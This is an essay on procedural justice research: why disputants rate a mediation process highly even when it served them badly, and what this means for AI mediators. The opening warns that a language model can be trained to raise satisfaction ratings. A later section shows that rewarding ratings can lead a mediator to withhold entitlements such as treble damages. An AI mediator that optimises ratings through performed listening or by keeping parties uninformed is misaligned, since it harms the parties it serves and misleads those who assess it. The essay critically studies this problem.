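# When participants are satisfied with a process that served them badly, and what this means for AI mediators

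## Procedural justice, satisfaction and outcome quality

Procedural justice is how fair people consider the process behind a decision or settlement, as distinct from its outcome. John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, began the systematic study of it in the 1970s with experiments on legal disputes. Later researchers extended it to policing, medicine, education and the workplace. The field's best-known finding is the fair process effect, in which people who think a process is fair react better to its result, even a bad one. Courts usually welcome this effect, but it makes it harder to judge a dispute process by participants' satisfaction, since a high rating may reflect good treatment more than good terms. The same problem applies to AI mediators, because developers can train a language model to raise these ratings.

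*Court Mediation and the Search for Justice Through Law* (Nolan-Haley, 1996) describes a case from a New York City small claims court. A man of about college age had bought a one-year health club membership for a $312 initiation fee and $75 a month. After two months he tried to cancel because he believed the club had misled him about its equipment. The club refused because he had missed the contract's deadline, and it charged his credit card for nine months in all. He sued for the $312. He had no lawyer, and the club sent its corporate counsel. A law student mediated while everyone stood in a hallway behind the courtroom, and the club agreed to credit him $200 and end the contract.

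The student wrote afterwards that the club's possible misrepresentation had "gnawed" at her. She put it aside to concentrate on what the parties wanted, and she thought that both left satisfied, "especially the claimant". If the claimant had proved fraud, he might have won treble damages of more than $900 under New York's health club statute. Nolan-Haley doubts that the student raised misrepresentation with him.

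The case is ambiguous. The mediator is the only source for the claimant's satisfaction, and nobody knows what a judge would have awarded. The settlement also released him from his contract, which small claims judges in New York generally could not do. If the contract had three months left, the release saved him another $225, making the settlement worth perhaps $425. That is more than the $312 he sued for but far less than $900.

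*What Do 'Lay' People Know About Justice?* (Irvine, 2020), a pilot study of five small claims mediation parties, quotes a Scottish claimant who settled for considerably less than she had claimed. She said, "I think I got more than justice," and explained that the other party had needed to learn that he couldn't get away with things.

### Who controls the case and who controls the decision

Thibaut and Walker sorted dispute procedures by two kinds of control. Process control is influence over how evidence and arguments are presented, and decision control is influence over the outcome. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes how the main procedures divide them. Two parties who bargain directly hold both. In mediation, they give up some process control to a neutral third party but keep decision control, since a mediator cannot impose a settlement. In adversarial adjudication,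 as in American courts, the parties or their lawyers present the case and a judge or jury decides it. In an idealised inquisitorial procedure, the inquisitor would both present the case and decide it.

In arbitration, as in adjudication, each side presents its case to a third party who makes an award, but the process is usually less formal. In the 1980s, New Jersey introduced compulsory arbitration for car accident claims of up to $15,000. It was non-binding, so litigants could reject the award and go to trial. When asked about their motives, litigants most often cited wanting to tell their side of the story, and they rated this above winning or saving money.

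That answer fits the early experiments. Bobocel and Gosse recount in *Procedural Justice* (2015) that disputants preferred procedures that let them present evidence, even when someone else controlled the verdict. The psychologist Robert Folger renamed process control "voice", and the word now covers any chance to state one's views before or after a decision. A party whose views cannot change the result has voice without influence.

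In practice, a party may have little decision control. Nolan-Haley quotes a newspaper account of a Manhattan mediator who warned a condominium owner that a trial could mean several more evenings of waiting, and that he might lose anyway. The owner, who formally controlled the decision throughout, gave in and agreed to pay $900. Parties may also decide without knowing what they are giving up. Oregon Courts' *Mediation in Small Claims Cases* (2015), an information sheet for litigants, explains that the parties keep control of the decision and that mediators may not give legal advice.

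### Four measures that surveys blur

A question such as "Were you satisfied with the mediation?" can pick up at least four different things:

- satisfaction with the process, meaning how people feel about their treatment;
- satisfaction with the result, meaning how they feel about what they got;
- outcome favourability, meaning how much they gained or lost in money, points or terms;
- outcome fairness, or distributive justice, meaning whether they think they got what they deserved.

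In *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), the psychologist Tom Tyler measured all four separately. His team telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and analysed the answers of 652 who had recently had substantial dealings with the police or courts. Most of these dealings were with the police, and only 18% involved a dispute between parties, so the data are only indirect evidence about mediation.

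| Measure | What the interviewers asked | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process | How satisfied they were with their treatment | 76% |
| Satisfaction with the result | How satisfied they were with the outcome | 69% |
| Outcome favourability | Whether they won in court, escaped a citation or arrest, or got their problem solved | 56% |
| Outcome fairness | How fair the outcome was | 80% |
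| Procedural justice | How fair the procedures were | 78% |

The scales differ, so the gaps between these percentages mean little by themselves, and the correlations are more informative. Favourability correlated with judgements of fairness at an average of .34, while judgements of fair process and fair outcome correlated at .61. People who did well tended to think they had been treated fairly, but the link was loose. When Tyler used all the measures together to predict satisfaction and attitudes to the authorities, fairness judgements explained an average of 24% of the variation beyond what favourability explained, while favourability added only about 1% beyond fairness.

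That 1% probably understates how much results matter. If winning makes people rate the process as fairer, the fairness ratings already include some of the effect of winning, and a single round of interviews cannot separate the two. The survey questions also overlap, since "how fairly were you treated" and "how satisfied were you with your treatment" are nearly the same question. Litigants' behaviour provides a partial check on the ratings. MacCoun reports an analysis of non-binding arbitration in federal courts in nine states, in which litigants' decisions to accept the award were more strongly associated with their procedural justice ratings (a standardised coefficient of .47) than with the size of the award (.20). Those decisions have consequences, because a litigant who accepts an award gives up the chance of a better one at trial.

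Comparisons of mediation with trial can give different results depending on which measure the researcher picks. Wissler's *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* (1995) reviews several. One pair of researchers found that litigants were happier with the general experience of mediation and thought its outcomes fairer. Another found no difference in satisfaction with the process, and only plaintiffs were more satisfied with mediated outcomes. A third found no difference in satisfaction with outcomes.

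### What people look at when they judge a process

Tyler also asked which features of an encounter were associated with people judging it fair. He took the features from Thibaut and Walker and from Gerald Leventhal, a psychologist who had proposed six rules for fair procedures: consistency, suppression of bias, accuracy, a way to correct mistakes, representation of those affected, and ethical conduct. Together the features explained 69% of the variation in fairness judgements. How hard respondents thought the authorities had tried to be fair had the most weight (.30), followed by honesty (.23), ethical conduct (.21), the opportunity for input (.17), the quality of decisions (.17), a way to complain (.14) and absence of bias (.07). Consistency with other cases made no significant difference overall, though people in disputes gave more weight to both consistency and the opportunity for input.

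Some of these labels are broader than the questions behind them. "Ethical conduct" meant politeness and concern for the person's rights. "Quality of decisions" meant whether, in the respondent's opinion, the authorities had gathered the information they needed and tried to bring the problem into the open. Nobody checked whether the decisions were good. Participants can observe courtesy and effort directly, but they usually have to guess whether a decision is accurate.

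Tyler later reduced the list to four elements, which the judges Kevin Burke and Steve Leben summarise in Court Review's *Special Issue on Procedural Fairness* (2008). Voice is the chance to express one's viewpoint. Neutrality means that decision makers are unbiased and apply principles consistently and openly. Respect means that they treat people with dignity and visibly protect their rights. Trustworthiness means that the authorities seem to care and sincerely try to help, which they show by listening and explaining their decisions.

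Workplace researchers often use a 20-item questionnaire that Jason Colquitt, an organisational psychologist, published in 2001. It has separate blocks for procedures, outcomes, respectful treatment and the quality of explanations. The procedural block follows Leventhal's rules closely and has separate items on expressing one's views and influencing the outcome. Someone with voice but no influence should score high on the first item and low on the second, a difference that a single satisfaction score would hide.

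### Rival standards for a good result

None of these ratings measures outcome quality, which is how good a result is by a standard other than the parties' ratings. There are several such standards, and the health club settlement looks different under each.

Joint gain is the total value that an agreement gives all the parties, scored by their own stated priorities. The settlement does quite well by this standard. The student thought that the claimant wanted out of the contract and that the club wanted to be rid of him, so ending it helped both. Mediation has an advantage here, since a small claims judge mostly decides who owes money. But joint gain doesn't measure how the parties divide the value. Whether the club pays $200 or $900, the total stays the same, because the claimant gains exactly what the club loses.

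A comparison with legal entitlement measures division, and by that standard the claimant may have done badly. But it is hard to find out what he was entitled to. Irvine objects that a mediator who wanted to make sure of matching the court result would need a judge's legal knowledge and power to test evidence, at which point "one may as well run the trial". Judges also differ, and a trial takes time that the award does not make up for. Researchers who lack a trial result often divide the amount agreed by the amount claimed (the monetary outcome ratio), but a claim is only what someone asked for. The comparison with legal entitlement also does not always count against mediation. California Courts' *Why mediate in small claims*, a guide for litigants, notes that someone who files too late must lose before a judge but can still reach an agreement in mediation.

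Nolan-Haley asks that parties know their rights when they bargain, so that if they give something up, they do so deliberately. She does not use the likely court outcome as the test either. Her demand seems to me more workable than that test, though mediators may resist it. In *CPR Mediation Committee Looks at Justice in ADR*, Standifer reports a 2024 discussion in which one participant suggested that concern for impartiality may stop mediators from correcting parties who are mistaken about their entitlements.

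Durability, meaning whether the parties keep to the agreement, is easier to observe. McEwen and Maiman's *Mediation in Small Claims Court* (1984) found that defendants in Maine were almost twice as likely to meet their obligations in full after mediation as after adjudication. Neil Vidmar, who had studied a court in Ontario, attributed the difference to some defendants having admitted owing part of the money. McEwen and Maiman's reply, *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics*, reanalysed some of his data alongside their own and concluded that the type of forum still predicted compliance better. *What Difference Does ADR Make?* (2017), by Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, likewise found that small claims settled through mediation or settlement conferences were less likely to return for enforcement within a year. But an agreement can last even if it served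 the claimant badly, because the defendant has good reason to pay if he owes very little under it, and the claimant has no reason to return to court if he never learns what he gave up.

If the club did mislead customers, its other members had an interest in a public finding, but they took no part in the private settlement and got nothing from it. Irvine summarises critics who make the same complaint about mediation in general, arguing that settling case by case leaves a company's wider practices unexamined and deprives the courts of chances to state public norms. That loss could not show up in either party's rating, or in measures of joint gain or durability.

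Each standard leaves out something that another covers, so an evaluator has to use several and say which one a settlement failed. Participants draw some of these distinctions themselves. For his doctoral thesis, *Does Mediation Deliver Justice?* (2024), Irvine asked 24 small claims parties whether they had got justice. Most were ambivalent, even though they had agreed to the terms. One reason was that their opponent had also had a say in the result.

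### Three strengths of decoupling

Decoupling means that ratings can rise or stay high while outcome quality falls. People who warn of it may be making claims of quite different strength, and each claim needs its own evidence.

Weak decoupling means that ratings explain little of the variation in results, which a correlation is enough to show. In Chicago, the correlation of .34 between favourability and fairness judgements implies that they shared about 12% of their variation. A rating so weakly related to results is a poor guide to any one settlement, but better settlements may still get higher ratings on average.

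Moderate decoupling means that some change in the process raises participants' ratings without improving results. To show it, a researcher has to vary the process, ideally at random, and score the settlements independently. The most likely cause is performed listening, meaning signals of attention and respect that have no effect on the proposal or the result. If people leave happier with the same terms, that is a gain, unless their contentment leads them to accept terms they would otherwise have refused.

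Strong decoupling means that pursuing ratings makes results worse. If the student mediator had told the claimant about treble damages, the claimant would have bargained from a better position, but he might also have thought much less of the $200 settlement and of the session. A mediator whose pay or training depended on ratings would have had a reason not to mention them. This is conjecture about one case, and testing it properly would require comparing settlements with and without such an incentive. A positive correlation between ratings and results among mediators who aren't rewarded for ratings cannot rule out this effect, because the reward is what would change their conduct.

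## Why people rate a process highly when it ends badly for them

Psychologists offer four main explanations of the fair process effect. All of them allow that someone can lose and still be satisfied, but they differ on what that person is responding to, and so on when people's ratings of a process should not match their results.

### Voice as a route to a better result

Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental explanation, that people value voice because it improves their expected result. A disputant who must leave the decision to a judge can still improve the odds by making sure the judge hears the best evidence. If this explanation is complete, people should place no value on voice that they know has no influence, and performed listening should satisfy only those who wrongly believe it gives them influence.

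Even on this account, a person can lose and reasonably call the process fair. Folger (1987), in *Distributive and Procedural Justice in the Workplace*, argues that people often judge a procedure by the results it usually gives rather than by the result they got on one occasion. In an example he borrows, six equally wealthy people roll a die to decide which of them will pay a $60 bill. Each faces an expected cost of $10 before the roll. The loser pays six times that but has no grounds for calling the die unfair. One satisfied loser is therefore weak evidence that people's ratings of a procedure don't depend on its results. Over many cases, ratings should still follow results, because people would stop rating a procedure highly if it kept giving bad ones. That assumes people know what results a procedure usually gives, and someone who goes to small claims court once in a lifetime has little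 way of finding out.

The evidence for the fair process effect is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it. MacCoun cites a correlational study in which perceived control did not account for the value people placed on voice, and an experiment in which students rated a process as fairer when they could speak, even if the decision was already final. New Jersey's arbitration programme also suggests that litigants care about more than money and time. After the state introduced it, private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases because litigants chose hearings instead, and cases took longer to end. But arbitration hearings produced a verdict on the merits, which private bargaining does not, so some of those litigants may have expected a better award.

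### Respect as a sign of standing

Allan Lind, a social psychologist, and Tom Tyler proposed the main alternative, the group-value model, in 1988 and later extended it into a relational model of authority. According to the model, people depend on groups that can reward them but can also neglect, exploit or exclude them, so they watch for signs of where they stand, including how people in authority behave. A neutral, trustworthy and respectful official shows a person that they are a member in good standing. Listening to them does the same, whether or not it changes the decision.

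Much of the support comes from studies of who cares most about how they are treated. According to MacCoun, the process has a stronger effect on people when they identify with the group concerned, when the relationship matters to them and when the authority belongs to their own group. In a survey of union members from several ethnic groups, those who thought the procedures were fair were generally more willing to accept their supervisors' decisions. The exception was people who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society. In two other studies, of workers in America and English teachers in Japan, fair treatment mattered more in conflicts within a group, and favourable outcomes mattered more in conflicts between groups.

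People who want the authority's good opinion should therefore be the most likely to rate a process highly despite a bad outcome, and those who feel no tie to the institution it represents should be the least likely. Feigned listening is also a more serious worry under the relational account than under the instrumental one, because the listener only has to seem respectful, without convincing people that they have influence. People who realize the listening is feigned should react badly, but until then it should work as well as real listening.

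Lind and colleagues surveyed 996 workers who had been fired or laid off. How the workers felt their employers had treated them at the termination predicted their decision to sue better than the expected value of the lawsuit did. Follow-up interviews four months later suggested that this feeling was more likely a cause of the decision than a rationalisation of it. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per termination by making sure that workers saw their treatment as honest and respectful. Because the saving depends on what workers perceive, an employer has no reason, on this estimate alone, to prefer honest and respectful treatment to a convincing imitation that costs less, though the real treatment may be the surest way to create that perception.

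### The process as a stand-in for an unclear result

Fairness heuristic theory, which Lind developed with the Dutch psychologist Kees van den Bos, begins with the uncertainty people face when they have to give others some control over their future and want to know whether they can trust them. They use whatever evidence they have, so if they cannot tell whether a result is fair, they judge it by the process, and if they know the result but not the process, they judge the process by the result.

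The theory predicts that the fair process effect should shrink under certain conditions, and experimenters have created several of them. MacCoun reports that voice made less difference when participants already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, when they knew what other people had received, or when they learned the outcome before they learned about the process. The effect rarely disappeared. He notes that nobody has good data on how often these conditions arise outside the laboratory.

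Conditions in small claims mediation seem to be nearly the opposite. A claimant knows the sum on offer, but usually not what similar claimants got or what a judge would award, and spends perhaps an hour with the mediator before there is any result to judge. The theory implies that claimants will base their ratings largely on the mediator's manner. It also implies that a remedy is to give them a reliable comparison, so that they have less need to guess from the process whether the sum is fair.

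Tyler noted that people give procedural fairness less weight when they assess decisions about welfare or taxes, where they already know the outcome. Fox (1999), in *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice*, quotes his suggestion that authorities explain their decision making before people learn the outcomes, because this would help the authorities gain compliance. Fox, a psychologist and a critic of the field, calls that manipulation. The word is too strong for an official who explains an honest procedure in advance, though it would fit one who chose that order so that people would judge the outcome less closely.

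### Resentment needs a better result in view

In Folger's referent cognitions theory, people resent a bad result when they can easily imagine a better one and the events that prevented it look improper. He illustrates the role of imagination with a vignette by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two passengers share a limousine and reach the airport 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One flight left on time, and the other was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. 96% of respondents thought the passenger whose flight was delayed would be more upset. However, that passenger can resent missing his flight only if someone is to blame, such as a driver who took a wrong turn.

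Folger and colleagues tested the combination in an experiment where people competed for a reward and lost. Some of them lost under a scoring procedure that had no good justification. The experimenters told one group of these people that fair scoring would have given them the reward, and told another that they would have lost anyway. The unfair procedure caused marked resentment only in the first group. People seldom have such information in ordinary life, and Folger thinks they imagine what a normal procedure would probably have produced. He quotes a professor who had been denied tenure and believed the university had used flawed criteria. The professor claimed that proper criteria would have made a different decision significantly more likely, but not that they would have guaranteed one.

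A later version of the theory emphasises blame more. *Procedural Fairness, Outcome Favorability, and Judgments of an Authority's Responsibility* reports three studies in which employees with unfavourable outcomes held an authority more responsible if its procedures had been less fair. In two of them, this difference in blame helped explain the employees' reactions.

If Folger is right, a mediator can avoid resentment by behaving well or by keeping the better result out of the party's mind. Both may have contributed to the health club claimant's satisfaction, if the student mediator was considerate and didn't mention treble damages. But the theory also gives some reason to think that telling him about them would not have ruined her rating. If he had known about them and taken the $200 anyway, he could have imagined a better result, but he would have had no misconduct to blame for missing it.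 He might have been less pleased with the money without thinking worse of her. Of the four accounts, this one links satisfaction to ignorance most directly, and it is also the one that suggests how a mediator could inform the party with only a tolerable loss of satisfaction.

### Treatment counts most when the result is bad

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed results from 45 samples of people, including litigants, job applicants and employees facing layoffs or pay freezes. Fair process usually made more difference to people whose outcomes were poor, so outcomes affected people's reactions less when they thought the process was fair. Reactions were worst when the outcome was poor and the process seemed unfair. In one experiment, by the organisational psychologist Jerald Greenberg, participants did a clerical task and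 then had a chance to take money that wasn't theirs. They stole most when the experimenter had both underpaid them and treated them unfairly.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld think that several of the theories could produce the same pattern, each perhaps in different circumstances, so their review does not settle which is right. They did not pool the effect sizes, because the studies measured such different reactions. The review is therefore better evidence for the common direction of the effects than for their size. The pattern sometimes reversed when researchers asked people to evaluate themselves instead of the decision or the organisation.

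If outcomes affect people's reactions less when the process is fair, then satisfaction ratings of consistently courteous mediators should reveal less about their settlements than ratings of a mixed group. A mediation programme that trains all its mediators to listen well may therefore improve every session but make its satisfaction survey less useful for finding out which mediators get good terms.

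### What people want beforehand and what they judge by afterwards

The theories might also apply at different times. Tyler, Huo and Lind (1999), in *The Two Psychologies of Conflict Resolution*, noticed that most support for the instrumental account came from studies of which procedure people would choose, while most support for the relational account came from studies of how people rated a procedure they had been through. They ran or reanalysed four studies that covered both choices and ratings.

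In one study, 774 students in Berkeley, Hong Kong and Osnabrück imagined a conflict over money or an insult and considered seven ways of handling it, from ignoring it to arbitration. They then recalled a real conflict and said whether they would handle it the same way again. In another, American and Japanese students answered questions about an imagined conflict and then about a real discussion with a professor. A third used a national survey of injured Americans, some of whom had thought about claiming compensation and some of whom had received it. In a fourth, Chicago employees said whether they would sue if their company fired them, and whether they had considered going to court over a recent real incident with a supervisor.

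The table gives standardised regression weights for how strongly results and treatment predicted people's judgements. A weight near zero means the factor made almost no difference once the other was taken into account.

| Study | Result, before | Treatment, before | Result, after | Treatment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in three countries | .54 | .17 | .27 | .30 |
| American and Japanese students | .47 | .16 | .18 | .50 |
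| Injured Americans | .12 | .05 | −.06 | .54 |
| Chicago employees | .51 and .64 | .03 and .04 | .17 | .40 |

"Result" means the employees' estimated chance of winning in court, or the amount of money the injured people expected or received. The employees' two figures beforehand come from two imagined firings.

The direction is the same in all four studies, but the evidence is uneven. Among the students in three countries, treatment gained weight afterwards, but only enough to roughly match results. In the injury survey, the gap beforehand was not statistically significant, and the two factors together explained only 2% of the variation in how far people pursued a claim. The weight of −.06 for money afterwards comes from 223 people who had all received some payment, so it leaves out claimants who got nothing, for whom money might have mattered most. When Tyler and colleagues replaced the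 dollar amount with people's opinion of whether it was adequate, treatment had a weight of .90 and the model explained 93% of the variation in satisfaction, a figure so high that the survey questions were probably measuring nearly the same thing. None of the four studies included interviews with the same people before and after a dispute, and even the injured claimants had to remember what they had expected.

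Tyler and colleagues argue that people believe in a "myth of self-interest", a phrase taken from the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner. People expect money to make them happy, choose accordingly, and then find that they mind disrespect far more than they had expected. This would help explain why courts struggle to attract people to mediation even though those who try it tend to rate it well. Tyler and colleagues see this as possible psychological support for compulsory mediation, since people may have to go through the process before they can appreciate it.

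That inference assumes that the later judgement is more accurate, but MacCoun is not sure it is. People make peace with what they can no longer change, which psychologists call dissonance reduction, and someone who has signed a poor settlement has a motive to decide that the money was not what mattered. Both the earlier and the later judgement can be distorted. The study of the three student groups also gives some reason to be cautious about how much people come to appreciate any process, because their average feeling about the real conflict was negative whichever of the seven methods they had used.

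Satisfaction surveys record only the judgement people make after the process. This matters most when one person's rating guides another's choice. Someone looking for a mediator will probably want to know who gets good results, but the ratings they consult will come from people who have since switched to judging by how they were treated.

### The charge of false consciousness

A party may get a poor result and still be satisfied because of how they were treated. Some scholars have called this false consciousness, a Marxist term for beliefs that lead people to accept arrangements that harm them. Fox uses the social psychologist John Jost's definition, which requires that the beliefs be false, go against the holder's interests, and help keep the holder at a disadvantage.

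Ronald Cohen, another social psychologist, raised the concern in 1985 about schemes that let employees take part in company decisions. He argued that because employers and employees have conflicting interests, an employer may offer limited participation as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment". Workers sometimes see through this and get angrier than if nobody had consulted them, a reaction known as the frustration effect. Cohen thought such reactions were generally absent in legal settings, because people there see the decision maker as neutral. If he was right, a mediator who listens only for show is less likely to anger people than a manager who does the same. Workers can see that the manager is on the other side, while the mediator's neutrality, which is real if limited, makes parties less inclined to ask whether the listening had any effect.

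The Fourteenth Amendment promises both due process and the equal protection of the laws. In *Fourteenth Amendment and Symbolic Legality: Let Them Eat Due Process*, Haney (1991) argued that the United States Supreme Court offered ineffective procedural protections where people needed real remedies for inequality. He supported the argument with *McCleskey v. Kemp*, a case about racial discrimination in death sentences. He was criticizing the Court's choice of remedy, so the article is not evidence that satisfied litigants are mistaken. It is relevant here because better procedure can take the place of a better result without anyone deceiving the people affected.

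Fox directed this criticism at researchers. He wrote that procedures that look fair may not be, and that even a technically fair hearing can precede an outcome the law has already fixed. He also objected to turning the finding that people care about procedure into advice that they should. Tyler himself had written that leaders may find it easier to create "perceived fairness" than to solve problems, which supported Fox's case. Tyler maintained that his research was neutral on whether people ought to be satisfied, but Fox found this hard to reconcile with Tyler's approving remark that fair procedures act as a "cushion of support" for unpopular decisions. The inconsistency is real, and Tyler may have been too optimistic about who would use his findings, but neither problem makes him wrong about what leads people to accept decisions.

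The sociologist Erving Goffman had described the technique decades earlier in *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952). The paper begins with confidence tricksters, who let a victim, or "mark", win a little, persuade him to invest more, and then arrange for him to lose it all. Most of the gang then leaves, but one member may stay to console the mark so that he does not go to the police. Goffman thought the mark was angry about more than the money. The mark had believed he was shrewd and now had to think of himself as a fool, so the consoler's task was to give him a bearable way of seeing himself. This is close to the relational account, except that the person offering respect belongs to the gang that took the mark's money.

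Goffman found that people in respectable organizations do the same work. A manager may listen patiently to a customer's complaint, knowing that "the full expression of a complaint is likely to weaken it". Restaurant hostesses, grievance committees and others listen with apparent sympathy until the person complaining calms down. They need not have cheated anyone, and they may believe that the complaint was never serious. Listening does not always work. Some people complain to a higher authority, and some turn "sour", accepting the loss outwardly while withdrawing their goodwill. A survey might record those who turn sour as having accepted the result.

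MacCoun describes a modern case from a study of personal injury litigation. One of his collaborators watched lawyers negotiate a settlement with a judge without their clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that his client might refuse it because she wanted a hearing in court. So the judge put on a robe, invited her into an otherwise empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement.

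The story is uncomfortable, but it leaves out most of what one would need to condemn the judge. The terms may have been good, and she could still have refused them. If she knew that the lawyers had agreed a figure and she only wanted someone in authority to hear her, the judge gave her something she valued with little burden on anyone. If she thought that she was testifying and that he might change the figure, her consent was based on a mistake he had arranged. MacCoun does not say which she believed. The motive is plainer in his story of an insurance executive who asked him and a colleague how to make meetings between clients and claims adjusters more formal, to reduce the number of contested claims.

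### In defence of satisfied losers

One explanation is that people want respect as well as a good outcome. Huo (2002) treats voice and respectful treatment as resources that a group can distribute, alongside money. On this view, an observer who counts only the money undervalues what a claimant gets from a smaller settlement and a proper hearing. A study that MacCoun cites gives this some support. Patients who sued their doctors wanted honesty, recognition of what they had suffered and assurance that someone had learned from it, as well as compensation.

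The reply is strong when people get respect in addition to fair terms, since courtesy leaves nobody worse off, but it is weaker when they get respect instead of money. People sometimes make that trade knowingly, but the health club claimant had never heard of treble damages, so he could not have weighed them against a considerate hearing. The reply also does little to defend pretended listening, because someone who only pretends to take another person seriously has not given them the respect Huo describes.

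Acceptance also has public benefits. People who think the authorities treat them fairly may be more likely to obey the law and keep agreements, and disputes that end quietly spare everyone further conflict. In Chicago, Tyler interviewed residents twice and found that their earlier views of the police and courts predicted their later compliance better than their earlier compliance predicted their later views. A reanalysis of an experiment on domestic violence arrests in Milwaukee found that suspects who thought the police had acted unfairly were more likely to offend again, and that their view of the police's fairness predicted later violence better than whether the police had arrested them. But accepting a decision is not the same as complying with the law. In a Californian survey by Tyler and Huo, trust in the authorities predicted acceptance with a weight of .46 but compliance with a weight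 of only .12, and the weights for fair treatment were .32 and .06.

Even a large public benefit wouldn't show that the satisfied party had done well. Courts, opponents and society benefit a good deal from peace, but the person who gave something up for it may get only a small share of that benefit. Being satisfied may also be good for that person. MacCoun notes that many psychologists regard adjusting to what one cannot change as healthy, and disputes have to end at some point. These are good reasons not to make a contented person doubt an old settlement, but they don't justify keeping anyone uninformed before signing.

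Most scholars have become wary of the idea of false consciousness because it seems to give researchers the authority to overrule people's own views. The criminologist Gilbert Geis, whom Fox quotes, called talk of false consciousness patronising and warned that it can "explain" away the views of anyone who disagrees with us. A researcher who sees a low payment rarely knows how strong the case was, how badly the claimant wanted it over, or what a trial would have cost. Tyler similarly pointed out that a person may lose because her case has no merit. Fox accepts that people have misused the idea, but cites Jost's reply that psychologists routinely help individuals give up false beliefs that harm them.

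Both positions are defensible because they concern different things. Outsiders are badly placed to tell a claimant how much an apology should be worth to her, but they may know that a statute tripled her damages, or that the figure was fixed before she spoke. Correcting her on those facts leaves her free to value the settlement as she likes.

### Testing for a mistake

MacCoun proposes a way to study the question without first deciding which outcomes are just. He reasons that if satisfied people are mistaken, they must hold some belief that does not match what is happening, and researchers can look for the mismatch. They would examine how the cues in a procedure, such as a robe or an invitation to speak, relate to what people believe about the process and the result. They would also examine how the actual results relate to those beliefs, and how the cues relate to the way the result is really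 decided. If an invitation to speak makes people think they influenced the decision, but records show that it never changes decisions, they have made an error of fact, which researchers can identify without deciding what people should want.

A researcher studying the plaintiff in the empty courtroom would have to ask her what she thought her testimony could change, then compare her answer with what the judge was prepared to do. Neither her satisfaction nor the size of the settlement would answer the question on its own.

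The four theories suggest different errors to look for. On the instrumental account, participants are probably mistaken about how much influence they had. On the relational account, they are probably mistaken about whether officials were sincere. This is harder to check, though researchers could see whether officials who seem to care go on to do anything differently. Fairness heuristic theory suggests that people infer good terms from polite treatment, so researchers need an independent measure of the terms. Referent cognitions theory raises a difficulty for the whole approach, because the health club claimant may have lacked a true belief rather than held a false one. Comparing only his stated beliefs with the facts would not reveal what he was missing.

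MacCoun's suggestion of making the connection between procedure and outcome explicit beforehand helps test whether ignorance explains people's satisfaction. Ignorance is a good explanation if their ratings collapse once they know what their words can change or what they are giving up, and a poor one if the ratings stay high. The experiment with students who spoke after a final decision partly follows this design, but its result is hard to classify. The experimenter told them that speaking would not change the decision, yet they still reported more control than students who had no say. Their higher fairness ratings may have come from that illusion of control, from the courtesy of being asked, or from both.

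He also wants researchers to focus less on the people who receive decisions and more on those who design procedures. They could ask how authorities choose a procedure, how they describe it to the public, and whether they use an empty ceremony because they believe in it or because it saves them trouble. The plaintiff could have left equally satisfied whether the judge put on his robe because he thought she deserved a hearing or because he wanted the case closed.

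## Experiments that give people a say without influence

To test whether people overestimate how much their words can change a result, researchers need to know how much those words could have changed it. This is hard to establish in a courthouse but easy in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides the result. The experimenter can randomly choose who gets to speak, then give everyone the same result. If those who spoke still think the procedure was fairer, a better result can't be the reason.

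### Speaking after the decision

In a classic experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 students a task and set a goal for it. Some students gave their views before the experimenter set the goal. Others gave their views only after hearing the goal and learning that it would not change. The rest had no chance to comment.

Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke after it rated the procedure less fair, but still fairer than the students who never spoke did. The late speakers also felt more in control than the silent students, although neither group had any control over the goal.

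The comparison between late speakers and silent students is cleaner, because the only planned difference between them was the invitation to comment. Late speakers gave higher ratings for the same result, which is the simplest form of moderate decoupling. Early speakers are harder to compare with anyone else, because their ratings might have risen for any of three reasons: they had influence, they received a better goal, and they could see that someone had listened to them. We therefore can't tell from their lead over the late speakers how much people value influence for its own sake.

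The experimenter was also candid with the students who spoke late, which a mediator who only pretends to listen would not be. An experiment closer to that pretense would invite students to comment before the decision and then impose the goal the experimenter had already planned.

Even participants who were told they had no influence may have believed they had some. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) cites evidence that people who speak after a decision often think they may still affect their outcome.

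### Voice makes everyone expect to win

Hildreth and colleagues asked people more directly how well they expected to do, before they knew the result. They told 129 undergraduates that they would compete in a test of creativity, and that each student in the more creative half would win $5. The students had five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box. The experimenter then announced that researchers normally ask people to explain why their answers are creative. In half of the groups, the experimenter asked the students to make the case for their own ideas. The other groups heard that the experimenter would skip that step, and they wrote about their hometowns instead.

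Students who had made their case were more confident of winning than students who wrote about their hometowns, scoring about 0.65 standard deviations higher on a scale that combined six questions. Yet only half of the contestants could win, however many of them spoke. People often overlook that what helps or hinders them can affect their rivals too. Hildreth and colleagues cite a study in which students put their chance of beating a fellow student at 70% if the quiz was about television sitcoms and at 6% if it was about the native plants of the Amazon, as though the topic would be easy or hard only for them.

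This is the kind of factual error that MacCoun wanted researchers to look for, but it does not explain much of the fair process effect. In the creativity contest, the correlation between expecting to win and thinking the procedure fair was .035, which is almost zero. From their two experiments, Hildreth and colleagues concluded that higher expectations account for only part of the effect of voice on fairness ratings. The instrumental theory holds that people like voice mainly because they think it will help them. They do think it will help them, but this is probably not the main reason they like it.

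The silent students in the contest knew that they were missing a step other people usually get. Some of the difference between them and the speakers may therefore come from their disappointment rather than from any pleasure in speaking, and we can't tell from the standardised scores whether the speakers were too hopeful or the others too gloomy. In their second experiment, Hildreth and colleagues added a group who had no voice and were told nothing about it. Many earlier experimenters told participants that they were being denied a voice, partly because this sharpens the contrast. Attentive listening would probably add less to an ordinary mediation session than such experiments suggest.

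### When people don't know what others got

Fairness heuristic theory implies that process should matter less to people who know what others received. *How do I judge my outcome when I do not know* (van den Bos, Lind and colleagues, 1997) tested this by comparing people who knew what another participant had received with people who did not. Process affected people's judgments of their own outcome most when they did not know the other participant's.

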